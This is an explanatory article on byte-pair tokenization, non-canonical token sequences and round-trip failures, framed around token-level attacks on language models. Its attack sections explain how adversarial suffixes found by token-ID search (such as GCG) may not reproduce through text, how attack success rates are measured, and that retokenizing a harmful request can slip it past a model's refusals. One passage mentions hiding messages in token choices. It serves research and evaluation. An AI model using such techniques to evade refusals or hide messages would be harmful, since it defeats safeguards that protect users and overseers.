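# Non-unique tokenization and round-trip failures in token-level attacks on language models

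## How text becomes tokens, and why one string has many tokenizations

Large language models process text as sequences of integers called token IDs. Each ID stands for one entry in the vocabulary, a fixed list of text fragments, and a separate program, the tokenizer, converts between text and IDs. Several sequences of fragments can usually spell the same string, but the tokenizer produces only one of them. Many attack methods search over token IDs instead of text, so they can end at a sequence that the tokenizer would not produce from any text. An attacker who can feed token IDs directly to a model can also keep the wording of a request the same and change only how it is split into tokens.

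### Encoding, decoding and merge rules

Encoding turns text into token IDs, and decoding turns token IDs back into text. To decode, the tokenizer looks up the text fragment for each ID and joins the fragments in order. Encoding is harder because the tokenizer needs a rule for where to split the text.

The usual rule is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Gage published in 1994 as a compression algorithm. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted it in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) to split rare words for translation systems. Training starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of adjacent symbols in a body of text into a new symbol. Each merge adds one vocabulary entry and one merge rule, and the rules stay in the order they were learned. From the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", for example, BPE learns to join r to an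 end-of-word mark, then l to o, then "lo" to w, then e to the marked r. These four rules split the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er".

Most current tokenizers apply the same procedure to bytes, the units computers use to store characters, so they can encode any text in any script. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the GPT series from GPT-2 to GPT-4o, the first three generations of Llama and Google's Gemma among the models with BPE tokenizers, and *LLBPE* (2026) still describes BPE as the most widely used method.

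A toy tokenizer with three letters shows the mechanism. Its alphabet is a, b and c, and it has three merge rules, in this order:

1. a + b → ab
2. ab + c → abc
3. b + c → bc

The vocabulary then consists of a, b, c, ab, abc and bc, with IDs 0 to 5 in that order. To encode a string, the tokenizer splits it into letters, applies the earliest rule in the list that matches an adjacent pair, and repeats until no rule matches. The string "abc" starts as a|b|c, becomes ab|c under the first rule and abc under the second. The third rule no longer applies because b and c are not separate tokens, so the encoder returns the single token abc, ID 4. The longer string "abcbc" uses all three rules and becomes abc|bc.

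The result depends on the order of the rules. If b + c came first, "abc" would become a|bc and merging would stop there, because no rule joins a to bc. The entry abc would still be in the vocabulary, but merging could never produce it.

BPE also differs from WordPiece, the tokenizer of the older BERT models, which searches for the longest fragment that fits. In an example from Vieira and colleagues, GPT-2's vocabulary contains both "Th" and "ing", but its encoder cuts "Thing" into T|hing. Nor does the encoder always produce the fewest tokens possible. It cuts the made-up word "Thinging" into three tokens, T|hing|ing, although two, Th|inging, would have covered it.

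### Chunks, special tokens and the chat template

Before merging, most tokenizers split the text into chunks with a fixed pattern, a step called pre-tokenization. Merging then runs separately inside each chunk, so no merge can cross a chunk boundary (*TokEval*, 2026). Without this step, BPE would build single tokens out of common phrases. The patterns usually attach a space to the word after it (*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, 2025), so "the cat" splits into "the" and " cat".

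The patterns differ between models. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes GPT-4o's pattern, which groups at most three digits together, whereas GPT-2's pattern has no such limit. GPT-4o's pattern splits "12345" into the chunks "123" and "45". If the vocabulary contains "12" and "345", those two tokens also spell the number, but the encoder will never return them for this string. GPT-4o's pattern also splits a word before an uppercase letter that follows a lowercase one, so "camelCase" becomes "camel" and "Case", according to *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026).

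Such patterns can give unexpected results. GPT-2's was meant to separate possessive endings, and it does so in "OpenAI's system". But Vieira and colleagues point out that in "OpenAI Inc.'s system" it groups the full stop with the apostrophe and leaves the s alone. A punctuation mark can therefore affect whether the two characters after it end up in one token.

Some vocabulary entries, called special tokens, do not come from merging. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines them as reserved entries that carry structural meaning instead of linguistic content, such as the start of the text, the end of a turn, or the start of a user's message. They appear in the chat template, the fixed text and special tokens that a system wraps around each message before the model reads it. The Llama 3.1 template, which *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024)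 reproduces, opens with a start-of-text marker and a system message that gives the model's knowledge cutoff and a current date. Next come an end-of-turn marker, a header for the user's turn, the user's text, another end-of-turn marker, and a header that cues the model to answer.

A user's message is therefore only a stretch in the middle of what the model receives. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lightning v1.0*, a framework for training AI agents, write the whole operation as a composition of two functions:

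model input = encode(template(messages))

The template adds text around the user's text before the encoder runs, so the encoder tokenizes all of it together.

### How many tokenizations a string has

A tokenization of a string is any sequence of vocabulary entries that spells the string when joined. The one the encoder returns is called canonical, and all others are non-canonical. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of "penguin", which the Llama 3 tokenizer splits into p|enguin, although peng|uin is also a valid tokenization. In the toy tokenizer, "abc" has four tokenizations (a|b|c, ab|c, a|bc and abc), of which only abc is canonical.

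For longer strings a recurrence does the counting. Let N(j) be the number of tokenizations of the first j letters. Then

N(0) = 1

N(j) is the sum of N(i) over every i less than j for which the substring from position i to position j is in the vocabulary.

The reasoning is that the last token of any tokenization must begin at some position i, and what stands before it is a tokenization of the first i letters. For "abc" the steps are:

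- N(1) = N(0) = 1, with a as the last token.
- N(2) = N(0) + N(1) = 1 + 1 = 2, with ab or b as the last token.
- N(3) = N(0) + N(1) + N(2) = 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, with abc, bc or c as the last token.

A string of n letters has n − 1 gaps between neighbouring letters, and a tokenization either cuts or does not cut at each gap, so the string has at most 2^(n−1) tokenizations. It reaches this maximum when every one of its substrings is in the vocabulary, as with "abc", which has four. Most strings have fewer. For example, "cab" has only two, c|a|b and c|ab, because the toy vocabulary lacks "ca" and "cab". The number of tokenizations still grows exponentially. "abcabc" has 4 × 4 = 16, and each further copy of "abc" multiplies the count by four.

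Real vocabularies also allow many tokenizations of one string. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* that the paper's abstract has more than 10^267 tokenizations under the Llama 2 vocabulary. They counted 52 for the word "Tokens". That exceeds 2^5 = 32, the maximum for six letters, probably because the Llama 2 tokenizer puts a space marker before the word, which makes seven symbols and raises the maximum to 2^6 = 64.

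Listing 10^267 sequences is impossible, but counting them takes little computation. The same paper draws the tokenizations of a string as a diagram with one node for each position in the string and one arrow for each vocabulary entry that fits between two positions. Every path from start to end is a tokenization, and the recurrence counts these paths. The diagram can also be used to sample tokenizations with equal probability, by choosing an arrow at each node in proportion to the number of paths that continue beyond it. From the start of "abc", two paths go through "a", one through "ab" and one through "abc", so the first token should be "a" half of the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, sample this way to test how models handle unusual tokenizations. They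 also use one token per character as the practical upper limit on how far a tokenization can fragment a text.

A model can process a non-canonical sequence because it looks up a vector for each token ID and computes on those vectors in whatever order they appear. Ordinary training data doesn't contain such sequences, since developers tokenize the text with the encoder, which returns only canonical tokenizations. A few developers have trained on randomized tokenizations, for example by skipping some merges at random, a technique called BPE dropout.

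### Two round trips

Encoding and decoding can follow each other in two orders, and the two resulting checks test different things.

The first round trip encodes a string s and then decodes the result. It preserves the text if decode(encode(s)) = s. Vieira and colleagues make this equality part of their definition of an exact tokenizer. The toy tokenizer satisfies it for every string because merging groups letters without altering them.

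The second starts from token IDs. Decode a sequence T, encode the resulting text, and compare the IDs: does encode(decode(T)) equal T? This check can fail even when the text survives perfectly. All four tokenizations of "abc" decode to the same three letters, and the encoder has one answer for those letters:

| Tokens | Token IDs | IDs after decoding and re-encoding | Same IDs? |
|---|---|---|---|
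| a, b, c | 0, 1, 2 | 4 | no |
| ab, c | 3, 2 | 4 | no |
| a, bc | 0, 5 | 4 | no |
| abc | 4 | 4 | yes |

A token sequence fails the round trip if decoding it and encoding the resulting text gives a different sequence. For an exact tokenizer, the sequences that survive are precisely the canonical ones. If T survives, then T = encode(decode(T)), so T is what the encoder returns for the text that T spells, which is the definition of canonical. Conversely, if T is canonical, then T = encode(s) for some string s. Because the tokenizer is exact, decode(T) = s, and encoding s gives T again. This second direction relies on decoding to recover the original text, so a tokenizer that alters characters before encoding them doesn't guarantee that canonical sequences survive.

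Researchers apply the same test to single vocabulary entries. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), a study of poorly trained tokens, classes an entry as unreachable if decoding its ID and encoding the result does not return the original ID. The entry abc would fail in the version of the toy tokenizer with b + c at the top. *Learning Faster with Better Tokens* (2026) reports that token 378 in Llama 3.1 8B comes back as token 5809. Some tokenizers skip merging when a whole chunk matches a vocabulary entry and return that entry at once, so every entry appears to pass. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) turns this shortcut off before testing.

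Vieira and colleagues proved that if every entry in a BPE vocabulary is canonical on its own, a longer sequence is canonical exactly when each pair of neighbouring tokens in it is canonical. Joining two canonical sequences therefore gives a non-canonical one only when the two tokens that meet at the join form a non-canonical pair. In the toy tokenizer, the tokens a and bc are each canonical, but a followed by bc is not, because the encoder turns "abc" into one token. The theorem covers BPE's merging procedure but not pre-tokenization patterns, which can depend on text more than one token ahead.

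Round-trip failures also occur without an attack. A model can generate a token sequence that its own encoder would not produce for the same text. He and colleagues give the example of "having", which a model generates as h|aving. The surrounding software stores the word as text and encodes it again for the next step, which turns it into hav|ing. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *T1* when training an agent that operates a computer terminal. They kept the original token IDs, because re-encoding the text would have meant training on a sequence that the model never produced.

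### What an attacker can submit

An attack here means an input meant to make a model comply with a harmful request that it would normally refuse. An attacker with text-only access can submit only strings, while one with token-ID access can pass a sequence of IDs directly to the model. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own hardware has token-ID access, but hosted models generally allow text-only access. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing the robustness of models, points out that the interfaces of hosted models typically hide the tokenization step, and that chat interfaces restrict users further because the provider's software decides how to assemble users' messages into one text.

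A full token-ID sequence, including the template, is reachable if the deployed system would produce it from some text a user can enter. Suppose the toy system's template places the letter a directly before the user's message, and a user enters "bc". The canonical tokenization of "bc" is the single token bc, which passes the round-trip test by itself. However, the system encodes "abc" and sends the model the single token abc. The sequence a|bc is therefore unreachable, even though the template's part and the user's part are both canonical. A sequence can also be unreachable for a reason unrelated to merging. Many systems strip or neutralize special tokens in user text, so there may be no string that produces a sequence with an end-of-turn marker inside the user's message.

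An attack found by searching over token IDs may therefore have no text that encodes to it. Suppose a search on an open-weight copy of a model finds that a|bc elicits compliance. The attacker decodes the sequence to "abc" and types it into the hosted version. The encoder returns the single token abc, which gives the model different vectors at different positions, so its response to a|bc doesn't show how it will respond now. The attack might still work by chance, but the attacker has to run the re-encoded sequence to find out. Search methods such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which improves an adversarial suffix (a string or token sequence appended to a request) one token at a time, therefore usually discard candidates that fail the ID round trip.

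Researchers report the strength of an attack as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which the attack gets a response that a judge counts as harmful compliance. The judge may be a person, a search for certain phrases or another language model. For n requests,

ASR = (1/n) × the sum of J(response, request) over all n requests,

where J is 1 if the judge counts the response as a success and 0 otherwise.

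The simple formula doesn't specify what to count or how to judge success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) asks authors to state whether their percentage counts individual answers or requests with at least one successful answer among several attempts. If each answer independently has a 5 percent chance of success, the expected rate is 5 percent per answer but about 40 percent per request with ten attempts. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight evaluators on identical model outputs and found that the choice of evaluator and cutoff could change the ASR and, in one comparison, which of two models looked more robust.

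*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying probability, which is meaningful only relative to a threat model. Its threat model consists of criteria for success, a distribution of harmful requests, and the conditions under which the attacker works, including resources and information. The attacker's kind of access to the model belongs among those conditions. An ASR measured by feeding token IDs to a model estimates the success of an attacker who can do the same. For an attacker who can only type text, the estimate holds only if the tokenizer can produce the same token sequences from text.

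## How language models respond to non-canonical tokenizations

### The probability of a string

A language model handles a sequence one token at a time and gives every vocabulary entry a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole sequence T, with tokens t1 to tm, is the product of these values:

P(T) = P(t1) × P(t2 | t1) × … × P(tm | t1, …, tm−1)

P(T) is the probability of one tokenization, T. Since the model could produce the same string in any of its tokenizations, the string's true probability, called its marginal probability, is the sum of P(T) over all of them. Suppose a model gives abc a probability of 0.0200, ab|c 0.0006, a|bc 0.0003 and a|b|c 0.0001. The string "abc" then has probability 0.0210, and its canonical tokenization, abc, accounts for about 95 percent of that.

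Researchers usually use the probability of a string's canonical tokenization alone instead of summing over all its tokenizations. Vieira and colleagues point out that these canonical probabilities can add up to less than 1 over all strings, because some probability goes to non-canonical sequences. A standard language model assigns some probability to every non-canonical sequence, even though its training data contains none of them, because the softmax that turns its scores into probabilities never returns exactly zero.

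### Why the sum is hard to compute

The diagram of tokenizations described earlier makes it easy to count a string's tokenizations and to sample them with equal probability. For "abc", two of the four paths begin with a, and one of those two continues with b, so a|b|c is drawn with probability 2/4 × 1/2 = 1/4, the same as each of the others. Sampling is also fast for long strings. In *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) drew 10,000 different tokenizations of a 300-letter sentence in just under a second on a consumer processor.

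One pass through the diagram can't also give the string's total probability or its most likely tokenization, because the arrows don't have fixed probabilities. In a language model, the probability of a token depends on all the tokens before it. The paths a|b and ab both reach the position before c, but c may have a different probability after each, so a program has to follow the two paths separately.

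Geh and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can solve either problem in general. Deciding whether any tokenization of a string exceeds a given probability is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly. Summing the probabilities of all the string's tokenizations is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to such problems.

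Both proofs translate a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a tokenization problem. The puzzle is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy all K clauses, where each clause lists up to three conditions and requires at least one of them to hold. The string is "abc" repeated n times, followed by K copies of "d", and the vocabulary is a, bc, ab, c and d. Each "abc" can split only as a|bc, which stands for true, or ab|c, which stands for false, so every tokenization encodes one choice of values.

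The proof then specifies a model that gives each "abc" the same probability, 0.45 × 0.9, whichever way it splits. At the k-th "d", the model gives d a probability of 0.9 if the choice satisfies clause k and 0.025 if it doesn't. For a puzzle with two variables and the single clause "x is true or y is false", the string is "abcabcd":

| Tokenization | x | y | Clause satisfied? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
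| a, bc, a, bc, d | true | true | yes | 0.148 |
| a, bc, ab, c, d | true | false | yes | 0.148 |
| ab, c, a, bc, d | false | true | no | 0.004 |
| ab, c, ab, c, d | false | false | yes | 0.148 |

The 3-SAT puzzle has a solution exactly when the most likely tokenization has a probability above 0.074. A fast method for finding that tokenization would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

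The proof for the sum uses the same string but sets the two probabilities of d very close to 1 and 0. Each solution then contributes almost exactly (0.45 × 0.9)^n, and all the non-solutions together contribute less than half that amount. Dividing the sum by (0.45 × 0.9)^n and rounding gives the number of solutions, which is three in the example.

These are worst-case results. They assume that a language model can represent any set of next-token probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, including those of a model that checks logical clauses. They don't rule out good estimates for trained models on ordinary text.

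### How much probability the canonical tokenization holds

Geh and colleagues searched for tokenizations more probable than the canonical one. Their program followed paths through the diagram and dropped a path once its probability fell below that of the canonical tokenization. This is safe because adding tokens can only lower a path's probability. They ran the search on three models, using an English sentence that they gradually lengthened. The search always returned the canonical tokenization, but its running time grew exponentially with the length of the text. For the word "Tokens", Llama 2 assigned most of the probability to the canonical tokenization and very little to the other 51.

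For rare words, a non-canonical tokenization can be more probable than the canonical one. Google's Gemma gives tongue|less 0.518 of the probability of " tongueless" and the canonical tokenization 0.474. In a more extreme case, the canonical Hyp|nop|atu|rist has 0.0004 of its string's probability, while Hyp|no|patu|rist has 0.9948.

Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, estimated the sum for longer texts by importance sampling. This method draws tokenizations T from a distribution Q that is easy to sample from and averages the ratio P(T)/Q(T). To build Q, they cut each text into blocks that roughly matched words, scored up to 128 tokenizations of each block with the language model, and sampled in proportion to the scores. They drew 30 tokenizations for each 800-token text and compared the estimated sum with the canonical probability.

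Including non-default tokenizations improved the log-likelihood by less than 0.5 percent in most cases. For GPT-2, the improvement was 0.45 percent on Wikipedia, 1.56 percent on Twitter posts and 1.99 percent on transcribed speeches. For BLOOM, a multilingual model, it was 0.10 percent in French, 1.00 percent in Urdu and 1.31 percent in Basque. Long, complex words seem to explain part of the variation. In the Wikipedia text, the default tokenization had a probability above 0.999 for 90 percent of blocks and below 0.5 for 0.7 percent, including "temnospondyls" and "semiaquatic".

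The canonical tokenization can dominate nearly every word and still hold a small share of the probability of a long text, because the gap in log-likelihood adds up over the text. The 0.45 percent gap on Wikipedia amounts to 0.0050 bits per character, or 5 bits over 1,000 characters. The total probability is then 2^5 = 32 times the canonical one, so the canonical tokenization holds only about 3 percent. For BLOOM on French, where the gap is 0.0008 bits per character, the same calculation gives 57 percent.

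Longer model-generated text is also less likely to be canonical. Vieira and colleagues define the canonicality rate as the probability that a sequence sampled from a model is canonical. If each token had a 0.1 percent chance of breaking canonicality, a sequence of 1,000 tokens would be canonical only 37 percent of the time. Geh and colleagues found this pattern in samples, and most of the non-canonical ones were code or text in languages other than English. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) describes a method that removes, at each step, the tokens that would make the sequence non-canonical, and notes that these tokens usually have low probability anyway.

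For short answers from a question-answering dataset, Geh and colleagues found that the estimated sum of probabilities over all tokenizations was almost equal to the canonical tokenization's probability. They estimated the sum by importance sampling with the model's own next-token probabilities, restricted to tokens that fit the string. Pohl and colleagues showed that this version of the method often underestimates the non-canonical part of the sum. They added up the probabilities of a set of distinct tokenizations, which gives a lower bound on the true value. The importance-sampling estimate was below this bound in 52 to 83 percent of cases, depending on the model and dataset. They still found that most of the total probability was on the canonical tokenization, and much of the rest was on tokenizations that split one of its tokens in two.

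The small share of a string's probability that falls on non-canonical tokenizations may carry useful information. Geh and colleagues had models choose among multiple-choice answers by estimated total probability across tokenizations, with the number of samples tuned on separate questions. Accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, rose from 30.8 to 33.1 percent for Llama 2, and it rose in seven of the eight other combinations of model and dataset. Pohl and colleagues left the canonical tokenization out of the estimate, and canonical scoring was then more accurate in nearly every setting. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 93.4 percent with canonical tokenizations and 81.1 percent with the others alone. The second score is still far above chance, so the probabilities of even unlikely tokenizations reflect what an answer means.

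### What models understand when the input is non-canonical

The tests so far concern the probability of the text itself. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models answer prompts with non-canonical tokenizations. They used three instruction-tuned models (trained to respond to requests) and 20 benchmarks covering general knowledge, commonsense reasoning, reading comprehension, mathematics and open-ended instructions.

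Each model received prompts in canonical form, in a random tokenization and split into single characters. The random tokenizations came from splitting canonical tokens further, with every possible split equally likely. From Llama 3's p|enguin, this procedure can break up "enguin" but can never produce peng|uin, whose first token crosses the canonical boundary. The table gives the average share of canonical performance that each model kept:

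| Model | Random tokenization | Character-level tokenization |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The averages hide large differences between tasks. With character-level input, Qwen fell only from 86.4 to 83.8 percent on the harder ARC questions, while OLMo fell from 85.4 to 36.4 percent on the easier ones. OLMo therefore kept 43 percent of its original score, but guessing among four answers would score about 25 percent, so these retention percentages overstate how much understanding survives on multiple-choice tests.

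Performance generally fell as the tokenizations became finer. Models retained more of their performance when they wrote out short answers than when they gave only the letter of a multiple-choice option. Zheng and colleagues suggest that writing out an answer helps because models respond in correctly tokenized text even to non-canonical prompts and can then build on that text.

Some tasks became easier with a different segmentation. Zheng and colleagues built four tests around the spelling or layout of the input and ran them on Llama-3.1-8B. The first three used character-level tokens:

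| Task | Canonical | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Writing words whose initials form an acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choosing the description of a piece of code | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |

For arithmetic, the researchers changed only how digits were grouped. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100|000|0. Grouping from the right gives 1|000|000, which keeps the thousands and millions in consistent places. Finer tokens don't help with spelling in general, though. On CUTE, an existing benchmark that includes character manipulation, character-level input lowered the same model's score from 68.0 to 52.7 percent.

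### Where in training the ability arises

Base models, which have only learned to continue text, respond very differently. Zheng and colleagues compared successive training stages of two model families, using character-level prompts. At best, 32 percent of the base models' words appeared in a list of 10,000 common English words, and their output contained forms such as "Yoou" and "haviin". Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example requests and responses.

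To find out which part of that stage mattered, they fine-tuned a small Llama base model in several ways. The model still gave fluent answers when a plain question-and-answer format replaced the chat template, and when training covered the requests as well as the responses. When no format separated the request from the response, the share of common words fell from 79 to 7 percent. It was 18 percent when they kept the chat template but filled both turns with pieces of one continuous text. The model apparently has to learn that a response is a separate turn and needn't continue the style of the request.

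Two further tests examined understanding separately from writing. In the first, the Llama-3.1-8B base model correctly repeated words split into single characters 90.8 percent of the time, and the instruction-tuned version did so 92.0 percent of the time. In the second, the models had to pick out the misspelled word from a pair. The misspelled word was canonically tokenized, while the correctly spelled one was split into characters. The base model scored 48.2 percent and the instruction-tuned version 55.8 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

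Zheng and colleagues conclude that both versions recognize the words but treat the unusual tokenization as bad spelling, which only the base model imitates. This explanation fits all of these results, but the repetition test used common single words and included an instruction to correct typos, so it provides little evidence about how well the models understand long passages.

### Differences between languages

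Those results come almost entirely from English. Ghosh and Jyothi tested 27 languages on six tasks, and drew random tokenizations from the full diagram, so that tokens could also cross canonical boundaries. The table shows the average loss relative to canonical performance:

| Model | Random tokenization | Character-level tokenization |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
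| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama's loss under random tokenization is about twice the 12.3 percent that Zheng and colleagues measured, though the tasks and the sampling method also differed. Larger models did somewhat better. On a multilingual reading test, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost 14.6 percent under random tokenization, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost 10.8 percent.

Non-canonical tokenizations are usually longer, and the extra length alone could explain the losses. To check this, Ghosh and Jyothi used only tokenizations at most 5 percent longer than the canonical one, on a translated version of ARC. Accuracy hardly changed in English (88.0 to 87.9 percent) or Chinese (86.9 to 86.7), but fell from 78.3 to 73.0 percent in Arabic and from 78.9 to 71.1 in Hungarian. Across the 24 languages they report, the average loss was about 2.8 percentage points. Moving token boundaries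 therefore lowers accuracy even when length barely changes, but much less in some languages than in others.

The effect of retokenization also seems to depend on how finely the tokenizer already splits a language. Ghosh and Jyothi analysed four languages separately and found that questions with more canonical tokens per word were less likely to survive retokenization, even after accounting for whether the model had answered them correctly in canonical form. The association was strong in English and Chinese and weak in Basque and Italian.

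Accuracy can also fall only slightly because the non-canonical tokenization differs little from the canonical one. Qwen's tokenizer splits Gujarati almost into single characters, so a typical test sentence has only about 13 possible tokenizations, compared with roughly 10^60 under Gemma's tokenizer. With character-level input, Qwen's score on the translated ARC questions fell from 54.3 to 52.8 percent, and Gemma's fell from 60.8 to 50.3 percent. Ghosh and Jyothi left Gujarati and eight similar languages out of their main comparison for this reason.

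They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on English questions, with 30 copies of each question in tokenizations of varied length. Averaged over all languages, accuracy rose from 71.8 to 74.8 percent with random tokenizations and from 78.3 to 81.8 percent with canonical ones. The relative loss from random tokenization stayed at about 8.6 percent, so the training improved the model's answers without making it much less sensitive to the choice of tokenization.

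### Why models read what they rarely write

Models give non-canonical sequences little probability, yet can often answer prompts written in them. These findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. For a prompt T and a response R,

P(T, R) = P(T) × P(R | T).

P(T) determines how often a model produces the token sequence T when it generates text freely. If someone instead supplies T as a prompt, the model computes only P(R | T), the probability of a response R given T. A model can therefore respond sensibly to a sequence that it would almost never write.

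A model can handle a non-canonical tokenization well as input but still be unlikely to generate it, as when a prompt stops partway through a token. Suppose the toy tokenizer encodes the prompt "ab" as the token ab. To complete the common string "abc", the model would have to produce c. But the encoder always turns "abc" into one token, so c never followed ab in training, and the model gives it a low probability. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a persistent problem in advanced models and see no conflict with their own results.

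They also cite earlier research on how models might learn to read unfamiliar splits. GPT-2 encodes " dictionary" as one token but its plural as diction|aries, so the two forms share no token. Learning how tokens are spelled gives a model a general way to relate such words, and it would also help the model recognize a word split into pieces it has never seen together. *Adversarial Tokenization* exploits this ability to get harmful requests past a model's refusals without changing their wording.

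## Why a token sequence changes when it is decoded and re-encoded

A model can process a non-canonical token sequence, but the sequence rarely stays the same when it is decoded to text and re-encoded. Depending on the cause, the new sequence may have different IDs, have a different length or even decode to different text.

The causes arise at different stages of encoding. *Delta Tokenizer* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) describes four stages in current byte-level tokenizers. The encoder first finds the written forms of special tokens and keeps them whole. A normalizer may then rewrite some characters, the pre-tokenizer splits the text into chunks, and BPE merges the bytes inside each chunk. Decoding mostly joins the text of the tokens. The resulting text does not record where the original tokens began and ended, so re-encoding repeats all four stages from scratch.

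### Merges inside the sequence

In the toy tokenizer, decoding and re-encoding the two tokens a|bc produces the single token abc, which changes the IDs but not the text. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026) gives a real example from the Qwen2.5 tokenizer, where T|he becomes the single token "The".

Re-encoding doesn't always shorten the sequence. In the earlier example, h|aving becomes hav|ing, which also has two tokens. With GPT-2's tokenizer, Th|inging grows from two tokens to three because the encoder splits the same text into T|hing|ing.

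Comparing lengths therefore does not catch every change. *Look It Up* (2026), a method for hiding a message in a model's choice of tokens, decodes and re-encodes the output after each new token and rejects the token if the length changes. This keeps the positions aligned when someone later reads the message from the text, which is all the method needs. However, the check would accept h|aving, although both of its IDs change.

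Such changes are rare in text that models generate. Dong and Qin decoded and re-encoded four models' answers to mathematical problems. Up to 5.2 percent of the answers changed, but never more than 0.08 percent of the tokens. *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) reports that an average of 99.5 percent of tokens in generated text matched after re-encoding. These rates of change are low because models give non-canonical sequences little probability. A search over token IDs needn't favour probable sequences, so its results can change much more often.

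### Merges across a boundary

A token sequence that re-encodes to the same IDs by itself can still change when other text surrounds it. In the earlier template example, the suffix bc is unchanged when re-encoded alone but merges with an a at the end of the prompt to form the token abc. The text stays the same, but the IDs change and the sequence becomes one token shorter. Similarly, Zhang and Cao note that a request ending in "pipe" ends in the single token "pipeline" once someone appends "line".

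Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundations of Tokenization*, call a decoder multiplicative if decoding two joined sequences gives the same text as decoding each one and joining the results:

decode(X followed by Y) = decode(X) followed by decode(Y)

The most common types of tokenizer have such decoders, but their encoders lack the corresponding property. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a short argument. Encoding two texts separately always leaves a token boundary where they meet. Encoding the joined text can produce a token that spans that point, as abc does, so the two results can differ.

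Added text can also break up an existing token. The version of the toy tokenizer that applies b + c first encodes "ab" as the single token ab, but "abc" as a|bc. Appending the token c to ab therefore gives ab|c, which becomes a|bc when it is decoded and re-encoded. The sequence still has two tokens, but ab is no longer one of them.

Digits behave similarly under GPT-4o's three-digit pattern, which splits "1234" into 123 and 4. Appending "5" changes the second chunk to 45. Zhang and Cao note that how far back such changes reach depends on both the tokenizer and the text, so re-encoding a fixed number of characters before the join isn't always enough. In their test, fastokens, a program that reuses old tokens without checking the join, returned wrong IDs for 78 of 279 requests.

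These merges cannot cross a point where the pre-tokenizer splits the text. They also cannot cross a special token, because the encoder sets special tokens aside before merging. But a chat template may place ordinary text between the special token and the user's message. Qwen2.5's template puts a line break there, and if the message begins with a line break, the encoder joins the two into one token. *AdversariaLLM* notes that re-encoding only an adversarial suffix misses merges with the text on either side.

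### Whitespace

Tokenizers often have separate entries for a word with and without a space before it. In GPT-2's vocabulary, "cat" and " cat" are different tokens. The three tokens "the", " " and "cat" decode to "the cat", which the tokenizer re-encodes as two tokens, "the" and " cat".

Llama 2's tokenizer adds a space to the start of every text before encoding it, and its decoder removes one space from the start of the result. A sequence containing only the token "cat", without a leading space, decodes to "cat", which the tokenizer re-encodes as " cat", a token with a different ID that decodes to the same text.

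This rule also means the decoder is no longer multiplicative, so decoding a sequence in pieces and joining the results can give different text from decoding it whole. The Llama 2 tokens " the" and " cat" decode to "the cat" together, but decoding them one at a time and joining the results gives "thecat", because the decoder removes a space each time.

Chat templates can remove whitespace from the text before encoding. Llama 3.1's template trims both ends of each message, so " cat" reaches the encoder as "cat" and gets a different token ID. A user therefore cannot start a message with a token that begins with a space.

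Agent software can also change whitespace. Yang et al. describe this happening with tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to operate other programs. The software parses a call and later writes it back out with different spacing, which produces different token IDs. He et al. add that such software sometimes repairs invalid syntax, so the model can receive a command that differs from the one it wrote.

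### Tokens that hold part of a character

Computers usually store text in UTF-8, which encodes each character as one to four bytes. Unaccented Latin letters take one byte, while most other characters take two or more. A byte-level tokenizer can split a character's bytes between tokens. For example, the Devanagari letter अ has the bytes E0 A4 85 in hexadecimal. Firestone and colleagues show that cl100k_base, the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, splits these bytes into two tokens, E0 A4 and 85.

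Together, the two tokens decode to अ, which re-encodes to the same two tokens, but neither forms a character by itself. If a sequence contains E0 A4 without a suitable third byte after it, the decoder inserts the replacement character � instead. This character has its own bytes, EF BF BD, so the encoder returns different IDs. The text also changes, and the number of tokens may change, depending on how the vocabulary splits �.

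The original bytes then can't be recovered. The token with E0 A4 and the token with 85 each decode to � when they stand alone, so the text doesn't show which one was there. In the other types of failure so far, except trimming and rewritten commands, the text still preserves what the tokens spelled.

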